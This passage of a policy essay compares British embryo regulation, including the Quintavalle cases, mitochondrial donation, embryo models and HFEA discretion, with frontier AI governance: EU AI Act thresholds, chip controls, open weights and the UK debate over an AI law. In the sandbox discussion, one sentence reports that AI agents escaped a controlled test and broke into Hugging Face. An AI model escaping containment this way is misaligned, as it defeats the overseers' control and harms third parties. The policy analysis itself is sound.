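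The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002. In March 2003 the law lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously upheld that decision in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*. They held that the words about fertilisation described when the Act's protection starts and did not limit how an embryo could come into being. Lord Bingham said that judges should read a disputed phrase in the light of the whole statute and the problem that led Parliament to pass it. He cited an earlier case in which a judge had decided that a tape recording was a "document".

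Emily Jackson, a law lecturer and HFEA member, explained the difficulty in *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, published by the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a fertility and genetics charity. Judges may not ask what Parliament would have wanted if it had foreseen cloning, because that would be making law, so they asked what Parliament had not intended. It could not have meant to treat embryos differently according to how scientists made them, since it knew of only one way. Jackson warned that the Act's words might in time be strained beyond breaking point.

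An angrier commentary, PET's *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, said the ruling "completely bypasses the need for a parliamentary vote". That is overstated, because MPs had voted 366 to 174 in December 2000 to widen the purposes of embryo research, after a debate largely about cloning. But they had assumed that the Act already covered cloned embryos, which was the point in dispute.

The second case concerned Zain Hashmi, a boy with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia. His parents wanted doctors to test their IVF embryos for the disease and for tissue type, so that cord blood from a new baby could treat him. The Act allowed tests to determine whether embryos were "suitable" to be placed in a woman, and the HFEA gave permission in 2002, according to PET's *Law lords back saviour siblings*. Josephine Quintavalle, who ran the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics, argued that "suitable"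 could only mean healthy.

Quintavalle won in the High Court and lost on appeal. In *Quintavalle v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2005), the law lords said that the meaning of "suitable" depended entirely on context, and that the Warnock Report had expected the HFEA to deal with sensitive new practices. The BMJ's report, *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"*, noted that the law lords thought the HFEA had enough discretion to allow even the choice of embryos on social grounds, though it was unlikely to license that.

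Courts can stretch a statute to fit a new technique, but only when somebody sues, and the people who sue choose which issues the court considers. PET's *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means* observes that anti-abortion groups challenged the law constantly, while people who found it too strict rarely did. The lawsuit also delayed the Hashmis, halting their attempts after they had produced 14 embryos, none of them a match.

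### Ministers, Parliament and the regulator

In November 1998 American scientists grew the first human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue. A British team could not get a licence to use embryos in work on Parkinson's disease, because the research purposes in the 1990 Act mostly concerned fertility and inherited conditions. The Act let ministers add purposes, provided that the research would increase knowledge about embryos or disease, or help to apply it. They had to do this through regulations, which both houses of Parliament must approve or reject without changes. Ministers drafted regulations adding three purposes, covering embryo development, serious disease and its treatment. MPs approved them in December 2000, and they took effect in January 2001.

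Parliament's only full revision of the Act, in 2008, took much longer. The government began its review in 2004, consulted in 2005 and published a White Paper in 2006. The new text dropped fertilisation from the definition, so the Act now defines an embryo as "a live human embryo". It also allowed ministers to extend the definition by regulation.

Parliament partly reversed the effect of the Hashmi ruling. It kept what the HFEA had allowed but removed most of the discretion that the law lords had found the regulator to have. Tissue typing is now written into statute, as Cherkassky points out in *Quintavalle*, but the same schedule bars licences from authorising embryo testing except for listed purposes and bans choosing a baby's sex for social reasons.

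The 2008 Act also prepared for a treatment that did not yet exist by letting ministers permit the use of altered eggs and embryos to prevent mitochondrial disease. In 2010 researchers in Newcastle showed that they could move the nuclear DNA from one fertilised human egg to another, leaving most of the faulty mitochondria behind. After three HFEA expert reviews, the Commons approved regulations in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. The Newcastle clinic got its licence in 2017.

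In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that seven women had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins. All eight were healthy at birth. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the level at which disease usually appears, but doctors will have to follow the children for years because the share can change. Fifteen years passed between the experiment and the published births, ten of them after Parliament had voted.

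The HFEA can also change its own policy without outside approval. At first it allowed tissue typing only for embryos that doctors were already testing for disease, so it refused the Whitakers, whose son had a blood disorder that no embryo test could detect. In July 2004 it decided to treat both kinds of family alike, as PET's *HFEA allow PGD for HLA tissue typing* reports.

The HFEA's committees judge whether new laboratory methods for treatment are safe and effective, and add those that are to a list of methods any licensed clinic may use. Clinics then report data for two years. In *The regulation of scientific developments*, a 2022 paper for its advisers on law reform, the HFEA admits that it has few powers between authorising a method and withdrawing it, and that it can remain poorly informed about results while clinics continue using the method.

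| Technique | First shown | Who settled the rule | When | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue typing with a disease test | August 2000 (first birth) | HFEA | December 2001 | 1.3 |
| Embryonic stem cells | November 1998 | Ministers, with votes in both houses | January 2001 | 2.2 |
| Tissue typing alone | August 2000 | HFEA | July 2004 | 3.9 |
| Tissue typing, lawfulness | August 2000 | Law lords | April 2005 | 4.7 |
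| Mitochondrial donation | April 2010 | Ministers, with votes in both houses | February 2015 | 4.8 |
| Cloned embryos, lawfulness | July 1996 | Law lords | March 2003 | 6.7 |
| Cloned embryos, in the Act's own words | July 1996 | Parliament | November 2008 | 12.3 |
| Embryo models | March 2021 | Nobody yet | | 5.7 so far |

These intervals depend heavily on the starting date chosen. The one for cloning starts with the cloning of a sheep, but by March 2003 nobody had yet grown a cloned human embryo to a useful stage, so the law lords' ruling was arguably early. Still, the regulator was usually faster than the judges, and an amending Act was by far the slowest route. The emergency law on cloning took nineteen days, but it only banned something that nearly everybody opposed.

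### Embryo models and the limits of the definition

An embryo model is a structure grown from stem cells, without fertilisation, that imitates an embryo. *Advocating distinct regulatory paths for embryos and embryo-like structures* (Cave, 2025) dates the first ones to 2018 in mice and 2021 in humans. Some imitate a whole embryo in its first week, and those made so far deteriorate after a few days. Others imitate only part of an embryo. For example, one trunk-like structure copies how the spinal cord and the muscles beside it form at around day 28.

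That trunk model shows why the fourteen-day rule would suit stem-cell models badly. A scientist can start with stem cells and produce something resembling a day-28 embryo without the model going through the earlier stages, so an inspector would learn very little from counting days in the dish. A model of the trunk alone may also never form a primitive streak.

British lawyers do not generally regard stem-cell-based embryo models as embryos, so scientists do not need an HFEA licence to make them. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research divided the models into "integrated" ones, which contain the supporting tissues an embryo needs to keep growing, and "non-integrated" ones, which do not. Cave notes that a scientist can move a model from one category to the other during a study by adding parts to it. The society dropped the distinction in 2025.

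British scientists meanwhile returned to self-regulation, the approach they had taken in 1985. In July 2024, PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a network of university researchers, published a voluntary code. It asks scientists to get ethical approval and to make embryo models no more complex, and keep them no longer, than an oversight committee accepts the research requires. It sets no fixed limit in days. As with the old Voluntary Licensing Authority's guidelines, compliance depends on scientists wanting to stay on good terms with their peers.

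Cave chaired the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' 2024 review of the subject, which recommended building on the code in stages. An oversight committee and a public register would come first. Legislation would then let existing regulators supervise the research in a "regulatory sandbox". They would permit new work in a limited, closely monitored setting and use what they learned to write lasting rules. A statutory committee might follow. The Council also wants the Act to state that models are not embryos and to forbid implanting them in a person or animal for reproduction.

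The Council wants a separate category because of what happened in Australia, where officials interpreted existing law as covering embryo models and research practically stopped. A British court or minister could do the same, since ministers can already extend the definition of an embryo. A model treated as an embryo would fall under the fourteen-day rule and its penalties, even if it could not develop.

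Cave goes further than the Council. She argues that a structure that closely reproduced an embryo would no longer be a "model", but that the law could still have good reasons to treat it differently from an embryo. This will not persuade anyone who thinks that what matters is what a thing is, regardless of how it was made. The law lords took roughly that view of cloned embryos. The debate over which features matter continues. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) reports that Naomi Moris and colleagues have just proposed an ethical framework for the research.

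Ministers have been slow to address embryo models. In July 2025 a health minister, Baroness Merron, said that the government had made no formal assessment of how to regulate them (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025).

### Whether the HFEA should have more discretion

In its 2022 paper the HFEA complained that the Act fixed too much detail. The mitochondrial regulations permit only two named techniques, so clinics could not offer another one even if scientists perfected it and it worked better. One such technique is polar body transfer, which uses the DNA in a small cell that the egg discards. The HFEA wanted Parliament to set principles and let the regulator decide which techniques satisfied them. In November 2023 it formally asked the government for more discretion to support innovation and for the power to issue fines.

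More than two years later, the government had still not formally answered the HFEA. Merron said in January 2026 that the government was "continuing to engage" with it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026). Danielle Hamm, the Nuffield Council's director, complained about the lack of a response in PoliticsHome's *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research*. On 4 June Baroness Deech, who once chaired the HFEA, opened a Lords debate on whether fertility law was adequate (Hansard, 2026). She asked for a select committee to examine the HFEA's proposals, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Surrogacy and reproductive law shouldn't be lumped together*. In its briefing for peers, the HFEA said much of the Act was fit for purpose but other parts were increasingly out of date.

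The case against wider discretion is that Parliament should set moral limits, because nobody elects the members of the HFEA. PET reported at the time that the ProLife Alliance told the law lords that even the Court of Appeal had usurped Parliament's functions. That charge would apply more strongly to a regulator that approved new kinds of human reproduction on its own authority. Concern about Parliament losing power extends beyond opponents of embryo research. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied?* (2021) warned of an urgent need to rebalance power between Parliament and ministers, who are more directly accountable to MPs than HFEA members are.

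In the Hashmi case, Lord Hoffmann said the regulator could settle ethical questions because Parliament kept the power to overrule it by regulation (quoted in The Independent's *Lords lifts final legal barrier to 'saviour siblings'*). But Parliament is busy, and by the time it reviews a decision, families and clinics already rely on what the regulator has allowed. Parliament's 2008 restrictions came more than three years after the ruling.

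The objection is weak for adding a third technique for replacing faulty mitochondria. MPs have already agreed that clinics may replace them, so the remaining question is mostly about safety, on which the HFEA's experts know more than MPs do. It is stronger for how long scientists may keep an embryo, because that is a moral question. Even the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' plan for case-by-case limits has a 30-day ceiling that only Parliament could move. Embryo models are difficult because the moral question of which ones deserve protection depends on the scientific question of what they can become.

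### The pace of AI

OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Ministers took 26 months to respond to embryonic stem cells, their fastest response in the table. In that time, a developer moving at OpenAI's pace would make five upgrades of that size, while the compute needed for a given ability would fall perhaps tenfold.

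Counting releases exaggerates the problem, though, because most new models raise no new legal question. The comparison should be with changes that the wording of a law doesn't fit, and AI has already had some. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it organised the duties around uses, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT, which was not built for any particular use, appeared in November 2022. Negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models. Its duties applied from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. The duties therefore applied 2.7 years after ChatGPT's release and became enforceable after 3.7 years, about as long as British institutions took over tissue typing.

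The EU AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024 with a threshold based on training compute. Six weeks later, OpenAI released o1, which did much better when it reasoned for longer. The threshold does not count the compute used for that reasoning.

British law forbids unlicensed work on embryos, so an outdated list of permitted purposes or techniques blocks something useful, as with polar body transfer. Patients lose out, but nobody does anything the public has not accepted. Scientists can go ahead unsupervised only when the legal definition of an embryo fails, as it did with cloned embryos for two months in 2001–02 and does with embryo models now. AI developers, however, may train any model that no law mentions, so an outdated AI law leaves the newest systems uncontrolled. Slow legislation is therefore much more dangerous for AI than it has been for embryos, unless the law first forbids unlicensed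 training and settles the details later.

### A definition that moves

Even then, the law would have to define what needs a licence. A model counts as frontier AI only by comparison with the best current models, so it can leave the category without changing when a competitor releases a better one. That definition suits a voluntary agreement among the market leaders, but it is a poor basis for a safety law, since a model that could help to make a biological weapon last year can still do so this year.

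Legislators have avoided this by putting numbers in the law, but they then had to provide a way to update them. The EU allows the Commission to amend the AI Act's compute threshold and other criteria by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. California's law requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU's method resembles the British regulations of 2001 but makes changes easier for the official proposing them, since a British minister must win a vote in each House of Parliament.

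### What the EU changed in July 2026

The EU has also amended the AI Act itself. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, came into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. It postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

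The main reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for instance, and European standards bodies were supposed to define what that means in practice. They fell behind, and companies protested that they could not comply with unfinished requirements. The postponement did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

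The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed it but seven and a half years after an app that undressed women in photographs caused an outcry in June 2019. Like the cloning law of 2001, it passed quickly because almost nobody would defend the thing it banned. Legislatures seem to take years to describe good practice, but they can prohibit something in months.

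### Rules or principles

A rule, such as the fourteen-day limit, sets in advance what is allowed. A principle states an aim, such as that research must be "necessary or desirable", and a regulator decides what satisfies it. Companies and judges can apply a rule without asking anybody, and lobbyists have nothing to negotiate, but rules go out of date. A principle lasts longer but gives officials more power. It is also a bad basis for sending people to prison, because they cannot be sure beforehand what is a crime.

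The HFE Act divides decisions between Parliament and the HFEA in a fairly sensible way. Parliament decides what no licence can allow, and the HFEA decides whether a project or laboratory method is good enough. The EU has done something similar for the largest AI models. The AI Act requires their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out how. Most leading developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Providers that do not sign still have the legal duty and must show another way of meeting it. This is better than the British position, where a 2023 White Paper gave existing regulators five broad principles for AI but no new powers to enforce them.

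How well principles work depends on the officials who interpret them. In its 2022 paper, the HFEA said that many regulators lack the ability to understand AI, and that an inspection would change considerably if the inspector had to deal with a machine instead of an embryologist. The HFEA was discussing software that grades embryos, which is far simpler than a frontier model. AISI has the expertise for a broader job, but it lacks the authority.

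Regulators may use sandboxes for AI too. The Regulating for Growth Bill, which ministers announced in the 2026 King's Speech, would let regulators test new technologies, including AI, under controlled conditions. Cave welcomed the bill in a piece for PET. This approach could work well for a tool that reads scans in one hospital. But a sandbox for a frontier model would have to contain the model, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a controlled test. The HFEA itself cautions that sandboxes do not suit innovations with serious safety risks.

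Moral and technical questions are harder to separate for AI than for mitochondria. Whoever sets a compute threshold decides which companies the law covers, and whoever sets the pass mark for a safety test decides how much danger the public will bear. Elected politicians should decide the acceptable level of danger, at least in outline. They could then leave the tests and thresholds to a regulator, within bounds like those Parliament set in 1990 on ministers' power to add research purposes. For example, officials could be allowed to tighten a threshold at once but need a vote to loosen it. The FRONTIER Act does the reverse, because it lets officials raise its threshold, which loosens the rule, but not lower it.

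## Commercial pressure, national borders and the spread of capability

However well Parliament drafts its rules, a British regulator can act only on what people do or sell in Britain. Embryo law has had this limit since 1990. The law has worked well for research in British laboratories, but much less well where patients were paying or scientists could take the work abroad. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, which has paying customers and is mostly developed abroad.

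### Why embryos are easy to control

Research embryos are scarce because eggs are hard to obtain. A woman injects hormones for about ten days, then a doctor collects the eggs with a needle, usually while she is sedated. One round might yield ten eggs. Some never fertilise, and some of the resulting embryos soon stop growing. Patients keep the best embryos, so researchers get the rest, and only if both people whose eggs and sperm made the embryo have agreed in writing. Either can withdraw consent until the laboratory uses the embryo.

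The supply of embryos for research has also shrunk. By the HFEA's count, patients donated about 18,000 in 2004 and fewer than 700 in 2019, although clinics were treating more people. Better freezing over those years gave couples more reason to keep spare embryos, and many clinics have no link to a research project that could take them.

Limits on the supply of embryos make the HFEA's job much easier. Laboratories get donated embryos from clinics that the HFEA also licenses. The HFE Act forbids paying for embryos except as the HFEA allows, which rules out an open market. Embryos also can't be copied, so a scientist who wants more has to find more donors.

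Embryo researchers also have little to sell. They rely mostly on grants and advance their careers by publishing. A scientist who secretly kept an embryo to day 20 could not publish the result in a good journal or use it to attract investors. Few people would risk prison for a result they cannot use, so this lack of reward may do more than inspections to prevent violations.

### Where patients pay

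The National Health Service paid for only about 27% of British IVF cycles in 2023, so most clinics compete for patients who are spending their own money and badly want a baby. Clinics sell these patients unproven add-ons, which the HFEA rates but says it cannot ban. One is time-lapse imaging, which photographs embryos in the incubator every few minutes so that staff can pick the most promising one. Clinics sold it for years before a trial of 1,575 patients, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, found that it did not significantly raise the chance of a live birth.

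Some lawyers think the HFEA has more power over add-ons than it uses. The Act makes the person responsible for a clinic ensure that staff follow "suitable practices", and the regulator could declare useless add-ons unsuitable. Clinics would probably challenge that in court. Even so, the HFEA has found it easier to stop scientists from doing interesting research than to stop clinics from selling useless add-ons, mostly because clinics make money from them.

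Patients can also buy services abroad that British clinics may not offer. Some American companies calculate polygenic scores, which add up the tiny effects of thousands of DNA variants to predict traits such as height or intelligence. British law does not let clinics test embryos for such traits, but clinics do read embryos' DNA to find the genetic faults the law permits them to look for. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that patients were using data protection law to get the raw results and sending them to Herasight, a company that charges $50,000 to rank a couple's embryos. The clinic must not choose an embryo by its score, but a patient can ask for a particular embryo without explaining why.

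The benefit is doubtful. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated that picking the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average with the scores then available, though companies now claim more. How the ban failed matters more to a regulator. The embryo stayed in a licensed clinic's freezer and only a file crossed the border. The HFEA cannot withhold a file that the patient has a legal right to receive.

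### Work that goes abroad

In the United States, the limits mostly apply to federal money. Every year since 1996, Congress has included a clause in the health department's budget that bars the department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. A laboratory with private money can do either, unless its state forbids it. In 2017 a team in Oregon reported that it had used university and charitable funds to create dozens of embryos and edit a gene that causes heart disease. New York's stem cell programme decided in 2009 to let researchers pay women up to $10,000 for their eggs, which would be illegal in Britain.

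Since late 2015, however, Congress has used another budget clause to bar the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, from considering any trial in which doctors would implant a genetically altered embryo. The clause also covers mitochondrial donation. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, got round it by transferring the embryo in Mexico, where, he said, "there are no rules". The baby was born in April 2016, when Newcastle was still waiting for a licence.

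The best-known breach came in November 2018, when He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 so that the girls would resist HIV, which their father had. Doctors can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to the risk of unintended DNA changes for very little benefit. China's health ministry had forbidden such work in 2003, but its rules carried no serious penalty. A Shenzhen court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime in 2021.

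Several American scientists had known about the project and raised no public alarm. British embryologists would have known whom to tell.

Preventive, a San Francisco start-up that wants to correct inherited diseases in embryos, announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million. That November, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its backers included Sam Altman and that it had looked at places where the work might be legal, such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says it will not attempt a pregnancy unless its research shows that editing is safe. Manhattan Genomics, a New York company founded in 2025, has similar aims. Embryo research was kept in check partly because nobody expected to make money from it, and these companies now do.

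### What held without a treaty

Surprisingly little of the work has moved, given how easily it can. No treaty binds the leading countries. A 1997 European convention forbids changes to DNA that children would inherit, but Britain, the United States and China are not parties to it. Yet when Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the rules of 106 countries in 2020, they found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none expressly allowed it.

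Professional societies write the common rules as guidelines, funders make compliance a condition of grants, and journals ask for proof of ethical approval before they publish. A scientist who ignores the guidelines loses funding and credit, which are most scientists' reasons for doing the work. In 2016, guidelines were enough to make the New York team stop before day 14.

These controls do not always work. *Nature* and *Science* both rejected the first paper on gene-edited human embryos, by a team in Guangzhou, partly on ethical grounds, according to its lead scientist, but a smaller journal published it in 2015. He Jiankui's case exposed a larger weakness. He wanted fame and had hired an American publicist, yet the risk of rejection did not stop him. Journals refused his paper and his university dismissed him only after the children had been born. In May 2025 three organisations for cell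 and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on such births, which suggests that they no longer trusted the existing understanding to hold.

AI has guidelines too, but funders and journals have little leverage over frontier developers, who do not apply for grants and can announce models on their own websites. A report by the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes what might take the place of funders and journals. In the middle of its three scenarios, developers of open-source models gradually release them more responsibly because they care about their reputations and want access to large markets, and Europe influences their practices through trade. This is plausible for a company that wants European customers, but less so for one that gives its model away, because Europeans can download it whether or not the developer sells anything in Europe.

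### Did clear rules make Britain a leader?

Lord Hunt told the Lords that Warnock's framework gave Britain a competitive advantage, and Verity Harding has argued that its clarity spurred investment and growth. Neither gives a figure for what Britain would have earned without the HFE Act, which nobody can observe. Some comparisons are still possible, such as where the main steps in the science happened.

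| Step | Year | Where | Rules there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human embryonic stem cells | 1998 | Wisconsin | No federal money, so a company paid |
| First gene editing of human embryos | 2015 | Guangzhou | Government guidelines |
| Embryos grown to day 12 or 13 | 2016 | Cambridge and New York | Licence in Britain, guidelines in the US |
| First birth after mitochondrial donation to prevent disease | 2016 | Mexico | No specific law |
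| First models of a whole early human embryo | 2021 | Australia and Texas | Unclear in Australia, guidelines in Texas |
| Births from a licensed mitochondrial programme | 2025 | Newcastle | Licence |

Britain appears in two of the six rows, a good record for a country of its size, but licensed and unlicensed countries both produced firsts. The British field has also stayed small, with barely more laboratories than in 1988. IVF accounted for about 3.1% of British births in 2023 and 2.6% of American ones, so the United States has nearly matched Britain's share without a national licence. The wider life sciences industry is a poor guide because most of it makes drugs and vaccines and does not involve embryos.

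Better evidence for Harding's view comes from Alabama, which lacked the kind of settlement that has protected British clinics from similar legal risk since 1990. In February 2024 the state's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under a wrongful death law. Several clinics stopped treating patients within days and resumed only after the state legislature gave them immunity in March.

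Clear rules are not enough on their own. Germany's Embryo Protection Act also dates from 1990 and is as clear as Britain's law, but it prohibits research that would destroy embryos, and Germany does not appear in the table. British scientists benefited because the rules allowed most of what they wanted to do. That also explains the current impatience with those rules. Danielle Hamm of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics has warned that Britain risks "falling behind" if its embryo rules do not keep pace with the science, as BioNews reported. The fixed limit that reassured the public looks like a handicap once other countries consider moving theirs. An AI licence would probably attract companies only if it gave them something they could not get elsewhere, such as protection from lawsuits or from a later ban.

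### Scarce data centres and plentiful copies

At the start of the process, frontier AI is surprisingly similar to embryo research. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. Nvidia designs most of the chips they train on, though Google relies heavily on its own, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

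The data centres are also few and enormous, so an inspector is much less likely to overlook one than an HFEA inspector is to overlook a dish in an incubator. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation in September 2026. Its computers could draw an estimated 946 megawatts, about as much as three million British homes use on average.

The scarcity is easing, though. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023, but a regulator who wanted to track every large cluster would still have far more to track each year.

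The resemblance to embryos ends once a company has trained a model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about 1,000 gigabytes. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory on those chips, enough to hold the model. A developer might need 100,000 chips to train it, but a thief or a customer with the file needs only eight to use it.

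Using a model is also getting cheaper very quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster, such as that of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test, which dropped 750-fold from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later. Although price was the wrong measure for a legal limit on training, it is the right one for judging how many people can afford a capability once someone has built it.

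Open-weight models then put the capability beyond anyone's control. The best of them are Chinese. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and a few months later that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months since 2023. The two figures measure different gaps, and test scores may overstate the ability of models trained on the output of stronger ones. But even a year's lag would be short compared with the time Parliament took to legislate on embryo research. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects such models to spread faster because they are cheap and easy to access, which could embed foreign systems across Britain's economy.

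If a licence for frontier training required an American developer to show that its model was safe before release, it would therefore protect the public from that ability for perhaps some months, until an unlicensed developer published something similar. The delay would still be worthwhile if hospitals and software companies used it to prepare. Anthropic restricted its release of Mythos to give defenders that kind of head start.

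### The money behind frontier AI

British clinics carried out about 77,500 IVF cycles in 2023, which at roughly £5,000 each makes a market of about £400 million a year. The largest cloud companies, which build most of the data centres for AI, were on course to borrow more than $300 billion on the bond market in 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Bank of England's November stability report. Borrowing isn't directly comparable to sales, but this sum is about six hundred times as large, and it excludes the companies' own profits and money from private investors. The Bank warned that share prices now depend on AI delivering the profits that investors expect. A regulator who delayed a major model would therefore put pension funds at risk as well as frustrating its developer.

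Developers are also turning to the stock market. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Reuters had reported a year earlier that OpenAI was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. Two Chinese makers of open-weight models, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

A stock market listing brings some openness, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about their risks. But it also creates many more people who lose money when a launch is delayed. Anthropic has tried to guard against this pressure. According to *Fortune*, a trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects most of its board, and the founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else. Like the HFEA's lay majority, the trust keeps people with a financial interest away from the decision. However, the company created the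 trust, and the trust's powers can change without a parliamentary vote.

The AI industry is also spending money on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group on the other side.

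*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the politics of AI regulation have shifted since 2023, when OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models. The federal government has since opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, and international meetings have turned from safety to investment and adoption. Spending is probably not the only cause, since rivalry with China matters a great deal in Washington.

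### Chips as a control point

If a regulator cannot control copies of a model, it might control the chips, as the HFEA controls the supply of embryos. The table compares embryos, chips and model weights.

| | Embryos | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies them | Licensed clinics in Britain | A few companies abroad | The developer, or anybody with a copy |
| How long they last | 14 days in culture | Several years | Indefinitely |
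| How hard they are to copy | Impossible | Needs one of the world's most advanced factories | Takes hours at most |
| What they are for | One research project | Any computing task | Any task the model can do |

Chips, like embryos, are physical objects that come from very few places, which makes them easier to regulate. The United States has used this since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips of a kind that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the American rules, and the model was close enough to the leaders to alarm investors in January 2025. The controls have probably slowed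 Chinese developers, but have not kept them more than months behind.

Washington's own commitment to restricting chip exports has also wavered. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The HFEA's fees give it a mild interest in more IVF, but they are much less than a quarter of the price of treatment.

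Engineers have suggested ways to make chips easier to track. For example, a chip could answer a signal from a trusted server, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had not gone to northern China, but not which building it was in or what it was computing.

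The main difference from embryos is that AI chips have no fixed use. An embryo in a research laboratory is there for a project that the HFEA has approved, whereas the same chips can train a dangerous model and then do harmless work. Their owner can also rent them to a customer on another continent. To learn what the chips are being used for, a regulator would need the cloud company's records. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify foreign customers who train large models, which would be the closest equivalent to the paperwork that accompanies a donated embryo.

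Controlling chips could therefore give regulators some of the power over large training runs that controlling embryos gives them over research, so long as the most capable models need a great many chips. It would have almost no effect on a model that is already in circulation and runs on eight chips. Britain also cannot run such a system alone. Parliament could license the clinics because they were in Leeds and London, but the chip factories and the companies that own most of the chips are outside its reach. It could require British data centres to register their chips, which would cost little and might be useful if other countries did the same.

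### The argument over a British law

This weakness is the basis of the government's case against an AI bill. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a national law. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed making pre-release testing a legal duty, and said that having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

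Reynolds spoke amid a good deal of pressure for tighter controls on AI. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just said that testing before release should become normal. Two days earlier, the chair of the Commons technology committee had called for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption (Politics Home, *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair*, 2026). On the same BBC programme as Reynolds, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said that AI training should pause.

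The government wants an international agreement first. Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he would seek a Manchester Compact among G20 countries at their November 2027 summit. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) lists the compact's four aims: human oversight, openness and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation, and directing AI towards useful ends. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit. He has set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, but has not given a timetable for a bill.

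A country without access to tools like OpenAI's would have to wait for somebody else to find its security flaws. Smith points out that in October researchers using those tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Early access to new models is also valuable to AISI. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, and officials fear that a new regulator would make companies less willing to give it early access to future models.

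The best evidence on whether regulation reduces access to AI models is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It supports Reynolds in one respect, that companies do seem to hold models back because of the law. Companies delayed a model's release in the EU or Britain, or withheld it there, in 68 cases, and the study tentatively attributes 56 of them to regulation.

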